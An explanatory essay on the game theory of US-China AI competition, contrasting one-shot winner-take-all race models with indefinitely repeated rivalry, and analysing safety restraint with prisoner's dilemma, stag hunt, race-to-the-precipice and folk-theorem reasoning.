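# One-shot winner-take-all races versus indefinitely repeated great-power rivalry

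## Races that end and rivalries that continue

American officials often describe their country's competition with China over artificial intelligence (AI) as a race. A race ends when someone crosses the finish line, but rivalry between great powers continues. The American and Chinese governments will still face each other after the next model, chip or weapon appears, and each will remember how the other behaved. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats a race and a continuing rivalry as different situations. A policy that makes sense in one can fail in the other.

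The difference matters most for safety restraint, which means accepting slower or more expensive AI development or deployment to lower the risk of accident, loss of control or escalation. A state that slows down in a one-shot race may simply lose. In a continuing rivalry, a state can make its restraint conditional on the rival's, and if it cuts corners it has to deal with the rival's response. If leaders mistake a continuing rivalry for a one-shot race, they may give up safety for a lead that lasts a few months. But leaders who rely on the rival's future good behaviour are in serious trouble if the rival is about to win permanently.

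### What would count as winning

The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared the contest with the space race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises Washington for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the underlying belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) gains a permanent strategic advantage, so the only rational course is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips. AGI usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human, but definitions vary, so two governments could disagree about whether anyone had crossed the finish line.

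Superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, which makes it a stronger notion than AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) analyzes a US-China race to superintelligence because the case that AGI would give a country a decisive lead is weaker. A country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and a country that developed it later could do the same.

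Neither milestone would end the rivalry unless it gave the winner power over its rival. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for such power, "decisive strategic advantage," which means technological and other superiority that allows its holder to achieve complete world domination. Among states, that means a lead large enough to dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the standard depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also require much more than the ability to destroy. Russia can already destroy American cities, but this does not let it dominate the United States.

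Most leads fall far short of a lasting victory. A first-mover advantage is the extra payoff a state gets from reaching a given AI capability before its rival, and it may be small, temporary or decisive. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect it to be temporary, because knowledge about AI leaks quickly to competitors. They argue that a state could win in a lasting sense only by conquering its rival, wrecking the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening annihilation until the rival submitted for good. Katzke and Futerman grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They conclude that this would take both a jump in capability too sudden for others to match or stop and a way around the rival's nuclear deterrent. Both pairs of writers agree that a laboratory milestone would not amount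 to such a victory, though they start from opposite assumptions about it.

Past contests also give some reason for doubt. According to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), victories in the nuclear arms race and the space race did not last long or mean much. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. American military policy mixes the idea of a one-time race with that of a continuing rivalry. In a January strategy memorandum, the US Department of War (2026) told its commanders that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that therefore "speed wins". But if the contest lasts that long, a single burst of speed will not decide it.

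### What restraint costs

Longer testing before deployment is one concrete form of restraint, but it could make it harder to meet a target set by Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War. In the Department of War memorandum, Hegseth asks for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion in buying them. The memorandum lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

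If a state instead tested every model for six months, its forces would use software about five months older than that of a rival on the 30-day schedule, and its developers would wait longer for reports from the field. In return, the state would find some faults in testing rather than in combat. Hegseth favours speed, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

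Human control of nuclear launch decisions has a different kind of drawback. A state that adopts this rule lets no AI system order the use of nuclear weapons, however good its sensors are. People need time to read a warning, question it and confer, and a missile attack may leave them only minutes. The state therefore accepts some risk that its leaders will decide too late, or die before deciding, and a rival who believed this might fear retaliation less. In return, the state gets a chance to catch a false alarm. Nearly all of the rule's drawbacks arise in a crisis rather than in peacetime.

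Militaries are under pressure to adopt faster machines. Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, expects the speed of decisions to be decisive in military competition. Arbel and Tokson fear that the same pressure will lead commanders to hand over more authority than they can oversee. They see an early sign of this in the war in Ukraine, where both sides use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

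A state that holds back for testing or launch control bears the disadvantage alone. Its rival shares the benefit, because a runaway system or a mistaken launch would endanger both countries.

### One choice each

Game theorists typically model this pattern as a game by specifying the players, their choices, the outcomes those choices jointly produce, and the payoffs (Axelrod 2000). A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome.

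Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between careful AI development, with long testing and firm human control, and hasty development without them. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. In each cell of the table A's payoff comes first, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A is hasty | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

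Each payoff has a customary letter:

- T, the temptation, goes to a state that is hasty while the other is careful (5).
- R, the reward, goes to each state when both are careful (3).
- P, the punishment, goes to each when both are hasty (1).
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a careful state whose rival is hasty (0).

A game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess. Game theorists call the careful choice cooperation and the hasty choice defection.

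If B is careful, A gets 5 from haste and 3 from care. If B is hasty, A gets 1 from haste and 0 from care. Haste is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both states end up with 1 although both could have had 3. This result is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. To reason this way, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes. A state could therefore conclude that it should hurry without understanding anything about its rival's aims.

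If T falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because leaders come to think a hasty lead endangers the state that holds it, the order becomes R > T > P > S. Care is now the best reply to care, and haste is still the best reply to haste, so the game has two Nash equilibria. Both states prefer the careful one. This game is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, after Rousseau's tale of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It is a coordination game, in which players do best by fitting their choices to each other's. Holding back is in a state's own interest if it is confident enough that the other side will do the same.

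How much confidence is enough depends on the payoffs. If A believes that B will be careful with probability p, care is the better choice when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

With T at 2 and the other numbers unchanged, p must be above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stag hunt in which the shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. In that game p must be above three quarters, so even a fairly trusting hunter may hunt the hare.

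Katzke and Futerman argue that a US-China race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, with payoffs of 2 and 0 if only one races. Restraint is then the better choice if the probability p that the rival holds back is above one ninth. (This gives the 2 to the state that races, as their definition of the game requires. Read in the usual order, their table gives it to the state that holds back, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did.) They justify the low payoff for racing alone by arguing that racing exposes even the leader to three dangers: a pre-emptive attack by the rival, loss of control over the system, and a concentration of domestic power in the few people who run it.

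Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also arrive at the stag hunt, though from a much milder view of the technology. They argue that anyone can run an openly released model, so AI is hardly a prize that one side takes from the other, and that both countries gain from trade and from avoiding accidental escalation. It is somewhat encouraging that two such different premises lead to the same game. But a state acts on the payoffs its leaders believe in, and neither argument shows that leaders in Washington or Beijing believe in these.

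A shared fear of disaster is also not enough on its own to stop a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers a Chinese system an equal catastrophe, a government that cares above all about its own survival would build.

Other payoff orderings describe different problems. A state that expects to win may prefer an open race to mutual restraint, so its P > R. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this Deadlock and warns analysts who observe a conflict to consider it before looking for a missed bargain. If both states rushing is worse for each than being the only careful one, the order is T > R > S > P and the game is Chicken. Each side is then tempted to press on in the hope that the other will give way.

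### The same choice, again and again

So far we have described a one-shot game, in which each state chooses once, receives its payoff, and has no later dealings that depend on the choice. Most formal models of an AI race also stop once one side has won, including the well-known one by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice round after round, and each can respond to what the other did before. The shadow of the future is the influence that expected later rounds have on what a player does now.

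Its strength depends partly on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff one round later compared with the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9 and one round a year, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today, and the same payoff in two years counts as 8.1. Impatience is one cause of a low δ. Oye observes that leaders in their final term are likely to discount the future more than leaders who are running for re-election or sure of it.

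The chance that the game will stop is another source of discounting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash pointed out in the early 1950s, in comments on the first experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, that a fixed probability of ending after each round is equivalent to a fixed rate of discounting. The two effects multiply, so a government that values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's and sees a 90 percent chance that the rivalry will continue has an overall discount factor, δ, of about 0.86.

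Oye sets three conditions for relations between states to resemble a repeated game. First, states must expect to go on dealing with each other, which is nearly always true short of global nuclear war, and governments generally do not know which round will be the last. Second, they must place a high enough value on later payoffs. Third, one round must not substantially alter the game for the next, a condition Oye considers quite restrictive. Decisions about military budgets tend to meet it, because a modest increase this year leaves next year's options much as they were. A surprise attack when attackers have the advantage does not, because it changes what both sides can do afterwards.

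AI competition could continue over many rounds or end in one. Fielding a new model a few months before a rival looks much like a round of budget decisions, since another round will follow. Gaining a decisive strategic advantage would be closer to the surprise attack, but more final, because the loser might never get another turn. It would be a terminal event, meaning that the game stops or can never return to its earlier state.

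For the United States and China, the first question is whether repeated dealings, and the reputations that states earn in them, can sustain restraint on unsafe AI when no higher authority can enforce it. The second is whether they can still do so if leaders expect AI to bring one side a decisive and lasting victory.

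## Models in which one winner ends the race

The best-known formal model of an AI race stops as soon as one team succeeds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described n teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first powerful AI. The race has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
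2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. A careful team that loses has protected nobody.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to μ, and a larger μ makes skill count for more relative to risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which matters a great deal if μ is 1 and very little if μ is 20.

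### How much safety the teams choose

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so its expected gain is about εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en).

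If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk, and a team with capability c chooses the safety level s = c/(en − e + 1).

If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, and the leader prevents this by setting s = Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk of disaster.

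Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of these cases. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster:

| What teams know | Risk when μ is low | Risk when μ is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en), for μ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], for μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

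Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1. If they know nothing, both choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is one half. If each knows its own capability, it chooses half of that number. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of two thirds, so the winner's safety averages one third and the risk is two thirds. With public capabilities the average lead is one third, which again gives a risk of two thirds. Changing one number at a time produces these risks:

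| Teams | e | μ | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity and a larger role for skill lower the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

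Surprisingly, the race in this model is safest when competitors know nothing about capability. This does not necessarily count against the openness on which arms agreements rely, because inspectors usually check whether a state has taken the precautions it promised rather than how capable it is. In this model that information would be useless, since the race ends before anyone could respond to it.

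Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging projects and favouring lines of research where recklessness gains little. They also mention agreements that would move teams away from the equilibrium, but nothing in the model would hold a team to one, because it leaves no room for later reward or punishment. Some newer work has the same limit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) mentions research that uses static games, in which firms decide once and for all, to study how the wish to finish first erodes safety. For rival states, it also matters that Armstrong and colleagues' model never treats losing to a hated rival as worse than a disaster, because enmity (e) cannot exceed 1 and a disaster has a payoff of 0.

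### Many rounds and one prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds rounds to the race. In each round, the players, who may be businesses or nations, choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is v times as fast. Players divide a small income each round in proportion to their speed, and those who develop safely also pay a cost. Whoever completes the required number of steps first takes a large prize, and players who finish together share it. A player who is always unsafe loses everything with probability r, and one who is unsafe half the time faces half that risk.

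In the standard example, the income is 4 per round, safety costs 1 and v is 1.5. Two safe players each earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round, and two unsafe players each earn 2. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which models a population whose members tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. They compare payoffs per round, so a prize that arrives v times sooner counts v times as much. When the prize is close and far larger than the income along the way, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > (1 − r)v, or equivalently r > 1 − 1/v.

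The value of r has to be higher for safety to spread. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one, with both payoffs multiplied by (1 − r)v. Against an even mix of opponents, a safe player therefore earns more than an unsafe one only if 1/2 > (1 − r)(3v/2), or r > 1 − 1/(3v).

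With v at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between those values, everyone would gain from universal safety, but unsafe development takes over. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent because a single reckless team is enough to beat all the careful ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reports less unsafe development when a few players have many more competitors than the rest. This result may apply to an industry of many firms, but it has little bearing on a contest between two states.

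The lower threshold depends heavily on counting payoffs per round. If players cared about the size of the prize but not when it arrived, two unsafe players would share the same prize as two safe ones, with an added chance of losing it. Mutual safety would then be better whenever unsafe play carried any risk.

Players can respond to each other between rounds. Han and colleagues include a conditionally safe strategy, which is safe in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Such reciprocity can protect cooperation in ordinary repeated games, but here, with a large prize close by, it changes neither threshold. An unsafe opponent gains half a step in the first round, and from then on both players move at the same speed. Retaliation keeps the gap from growing but never closes it, so the opponent takes the entire prize.

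Reciprocity works much better when the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more. In the standard example, with no outside monitoring, players who are always safe hold out against unsafe ones only if r is above 64 percent. For conditionally safe players, 25 percent is enough. Each round of retaliation now costs the unsafe player something it cares about. (Han and colleagues do not always welcome the result. Below a risk of 50 percent, fast development is better for everyone in this version, and they would encourage it.)

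A race can have many rounds without being an open-ended rivalry. Such a race fails Oye's condition that one round should not substantially alter the next, because a small early lead lasts to the end and decides who gets nearly everything. Two governments competing over yearly improvements in military software are closer to the version with a distant prize. If both believe that superintelligence is two years away and will settle their rivalry, they are in the version where retaliation comes too late.

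### The race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a short version of this race on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's. A race had at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

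The round payoffs were 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6, as in the standard example. A winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

Two players who are both unsafe earn more per round than two who are both safe, so a single round is a case of Deadlock. Over the whole race, the risk of a setback can reverse this ranking. Two players who are always safe can each expect 59 points, 50 from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 points (50 + 18) multiplied by their chance of avoiding the setback. Mutual safety is therefore better once the maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent. At a maximum risk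 of 60 percent, two players who are always unsafe can each expect only about 27 points.

Always playing safe is still not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. A player who plays unsafe once and safe from then on finishes half a step ahead of an always-safe opponent and collects the full 100 points. In a nine-round race, that player takes only one ninth of the maximum risk.

From the second round on, people chose unsafe development in 64 percent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in 56 percent of decisions in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers added the 10 percent group later. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict their behaviour. The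 data supported neither prediction.

The other findings are exploratory. The clearest is that people responded to their opponents. In a model that also accounts for race position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same human data with a different statistical method and also found that the opponent's last action was the strongest predictor.

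The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, a player was less likely to turn unsafe if ahead and more likely if behind. This association is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant when the analysis excludes each player's first move (p = 0.113). In the simpler model without interactions between the variables, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more unsafe. The experiment does not establish that fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices, though it is a plausible explanation for some of the behaviour.

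The experiment's design also limits how far its results apply to states. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so losing protected a player from one. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies studied is to start safe and copy the opponent, partly because a player who stays half a step behind an unsafe opponent avoids the danger altogether. Losing would not protect a country in this way if the winner built an AI it could not control.

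Using AI models as players lets researchers run many more of these races, but the results are a poor substitute for those from human players. Pham and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for humans. A small model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time.

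### When a reckless victory is not worth having

In the models so far, the prize is attractive enough for a player to gamble on it. Katzke and Futerman reach a milder conclusion by assuming that a reckless victory is unattractive. In their trust dilemma, a state holds back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. RAND researchers instead model the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman consider two ways for states to gain that confidence. One is commitment, which changes the payoffs. A government that publicly promises restraint loses credibility if it breaks its word, and if that loss were large enough, restraint would be its best choice whatever the rival did. But the two argue that no realistic commitment between states could change the order of the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

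This claim applies to reputation, because a damaged reputation is a penalty of this kind. A state that expects to be conquered unless it races will race even if others will trust it less. If Katzke and Futerman are right, reputation can help states reach mutual restraint when both already prefer it, but cannot make them prefer it. However, they assert this without testing it against past cases. The claim also covers only penalties for breaking a promise, not measures that would physically prevent a breach.

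Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in verification, which can change each side's beliefs about its rival but not the payoffs. Under their payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a side that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is also holding back. If mutual restraint were worth 5 instead of 10, the chance would have to exceed one in four. The more the two sides have to lose from a race, the less reliable the inspections need to be. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

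Katzke and Futerman argue that a state has no reason to cheat because the other side would see it and start racing too. But in a one-shot game with simultaneous choices, the other side cannot respond. Their argument needs at least one further move, and the rival has to make it in time. Much therefore depends on the detection lag, the time between a breach of restraint and the moment the other side sees it and can respond. If a state could build a superintelligence within that lag, the other side would discover the breach too late to avoid losing.

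Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster must be before states prefer to stop racing. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster for both sides, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A winner that paused causes no disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a state, losing without one is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the winner takes everything. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set C at 0, whereas here C can be as large as a government believes the harm would be.

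Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chance of winning. By how much depends on σ, which Roussel and colleagues describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas, it determines how loosely the result follows capability and speed. When σ is low, a small push nearly always decides the race. Let k = 0.15/σ, and let q be the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause as well when

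C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−k))q − 1.

If its rival races, the state still does best to pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(exp(k) − 1)q − 1.

For two equally capable states, q is one half, and the formulas give these minimum values of C:

| W | σ | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |

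Roussel and colleagues call the possible situations "worlds". In the top row, the world is Preemption if C is below 1.6, and both states race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the world is Trust, which has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's dilemma. It is an equilibrium for both states to pause, and also for both to race. If C is above 8.9, the world is Safe Harmony, in which each state pauses even if it expects the other to race.

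The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is well ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, C is 2, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader then pauses and the laggard races. Even while pausing, the leader wins about 62 percent of the time, so it has little reason to add to the danger by racing, while the laggard has almost no chance unless it races. American officials who want a large lead so that they can be careful may find that the lead makes China less willing to be careful.

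Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a mutual pause more likely. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but we can infer little from it about how governments weigh that concern against military advantage. The Department of War's memorandum, which treats testing as an obstacle to speed, suggests that at least one important ministry puts C quite low.

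They acknowledge that their game is played once and stops when either state develops superintelligence. They note that in reality the loser might go on to build its own, which would affect both the choice to race and the total risk. They also mention challenges to the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

### The ending and the shared danger

Some of these conclusions rest on the race having a final winner:

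- A narrow leader cuts its precautions to Δ/e because being overtaken once settles everything. If it could catch up later, a rival's success would cost it less, which amounts to a lower e and allows more safety.
- Retaliation fails in Han and colleagues' race because it cannot recover the lost half step before someone takes the prize. If another contest followed, the player that won by cheating would meet an opponent who no longer held back.
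- One unsafe move beats a player who is always safe in the experimental game because half a step wins all 100 points. Without the prize, that move would gain the player little more than a point.

Others rest on how bad a shared disaster would be:

- Katzke and Futerman's states prefer mutual restraint only because racing alone is so dangerous. If it paid more than mutual restraint does, their trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.
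- The chance of a stable pause in Roussel and colleagues' model depends on C. With equal states, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, it disappears if C is below 1.6.

The 13 percent threshold in the experiment belongs on neither list because the risk there was private. Making the risk shared would not necessarily help. When Han and colleagues let a setback hit the safe player too, their thresholds for a close, large prize did not change. A safe player facing an unsafe one would have got almost nothing anyway, so a setback could take little from it.

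*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result even though the disaster in its model does harm of its own. If a disaster harms every player equally whoever causes it, that harm is the same whether a player moves first or lets the rival do so, and it cancels out of the comparison. The bottom row of the table for Roussel and colleagues' model comes close to this case. When speed nearly always decides the winner, a state that pauses alone hardly reduces the danger, because the reckless rival will almost certainly win, so C must reach 53 before pausing is worthwhile. Fear of a disaster, however great, gives a government a reason to hold back alone only if doing so makes the disaster less likely.

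## How repeated play can sustain restraint

A state with no reason to hold back alone may still do so if its rival will respond in later rounds. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were T = 5 (hasty alone), R = 3 (both careful), P = 1 (both hasty) and S = 0 (careful alone). Suppose the two states make this choice every year, with no last year, and each learns at the end of the year what the other did. One strategy that can make care worthwhile is the grim trigger, in which a state is careful until the other side is hasty once, and is then hasty forever.

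### How patient a state has to be

If B plays grim trigger, A can be careful every year and receive R each time. In a series where each term is δ times the one before, the sum is the first term divided by 1 − δ, so this is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

Or A can be hasty this year and receive T. B will then be hasty from next year on, and A's best reply to permanent haste is haste, which gives it P every year:

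T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Care is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Moving the terms with δ to the left and the rest to the right gives

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R,

and dividing by T − P gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers above, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, permanent care is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. At δ = 0.4, care is worth 5 and cheating is worth about 5.7. Postponing the breach does not help A, because A would face the same comparison in any later year.

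B's threat is credible because, once both states expect permanent haste, haste is the best choice for each, and B has no reason to relent on its own. A set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it remains an equilibrium after every history of play, including those in which someone has cheated.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone hasty state got 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75. If an open race were dangerous enough to give each side −5, and being the only careful state were even worse, a δ of 0.2 would be enough. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, also used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that cooperation is more likely when a state gains little by exploiting the other side and mutual hostility does a lot of harm. He included how much a state loses by being exploited, which depends on S. The formula leaves out S because the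 calculation assumes that B is playing grim trigger.

A slow response makes cheating more attractive. If B needs k years to detect a breach and respond, A collects T for k years and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition in continuous time. In the example, restraint can be sustained with a delay of up to six years at δ = 0.9, but only one year at δ = 0.7. Six years may be too long in practice, because the formula assumes that A gains no more than 5 a year during the delay and that B can still punish A just as hard afterwards.

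### What the folk theorem permits

Grim trigger is one of very many possible arrangements. Game theorists knew informally that repetition allows many outcomes before anyone published a proof, so they call the result the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a version for players who discount the future.

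It relies on two ideas, feasibility and the minimax payoff. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by combining the outcomes of the one-shot game, using a shared random device such as a coin if necessary. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to when the player responds as well as it can. In the example this is 1, because a state facing a hasty rival can always get 1 by being hasty too.

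For two players, the theorem applies to any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. For each such pair, the infinitely repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs whenever the discount factor is close enough to 1. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin need a further condition, which makes it possible to reward some players without rewarding all of them equally.

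Two sufficiently patient states could therefore be careful every year and get 3 each. They could also settle on an unequal arrangement worth 4 to A and 1.5 to B, in which both are careful half the time and A alone is hasty the other half. B would accept this because an open race would give it only 1. They could also end up averaging 1.1 each, barely better than an open race.

Constant haste by both states is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. If A expects B to be hasty whatever happens, being careful lowers A's payoff by 1 a year with no later benefit. The folk theorem therefore shows that patient rivals can sustain restraint, but not that they will. Even far-sighted governments in Washington and Beijing could race forever, because haste is each side's best response to the other's constant haste.

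### A known last round

Restraint can become impossible if both sides know which round will be the last. Suppose the game ends after ten years. In year ten, neither side has future cooperation to protect, so both are hasty. In year nine, both know that they will be hasty in year ten whatever they do now, so they gain nothing from restraint and are hasty again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier year, back to year one. Fudenberg and Maskin note that a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end has only one equilibrium outcome, defection in every round, even if the end is very far away.

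The argument that a known end destroys restraint depends on the last round having only one equilibrium. A trust dilemma has two, so the states can agree to all be careful in the last round if no one has cheated, and to all rush if anyone has. If Katzke and Futerman are right that racing to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a known end would not by itself destroy restraint.

Doubt about the other side can also sustain cooperation when both sides know which round will be the last, though governments rarely do. Fudenberg and Maskin consider players who have a small chance of being committed to rewarding restraint and punishing breaches, even against their own interests. An ordinary player then has a reason to act like a committed one until near the end, because a breach would reveal that it is not committed. But Fudenberg and Maskin also prove that different kinds of commitment support different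 outcomes, so this result, again, allows many of them and gives little basis for predicting which will occur.

### Forgiveness and mistakes

Grim trigger punishes one breach forever, which is more than deterrence usually requires. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, punishment lasts a set number of rounds and restarts if anyone departs from it. In the example, cheating raises a state's payoff by 2 immediately, and each later year of punishment lowers it by 2. One year of punishment is never enough, because a later loss counts for less than an immediate gain of the same size. Two years are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54. Permanent punishment lowers the requirement only to 0.5, so patient states can deter cheating and still return to cooperation after a breach.

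Tit-for-tat is a simpler forgiving strategy in which a player starts carefully, then copies the other side's last move. Han and colleagues' conditionally safe players use the same strategy. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to enter programs in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as here. Tit-for-tat, entered by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won that tournament and a larger second one. Axelrod's 1984 book about the results, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, made reciprocity a standard idea in political science.

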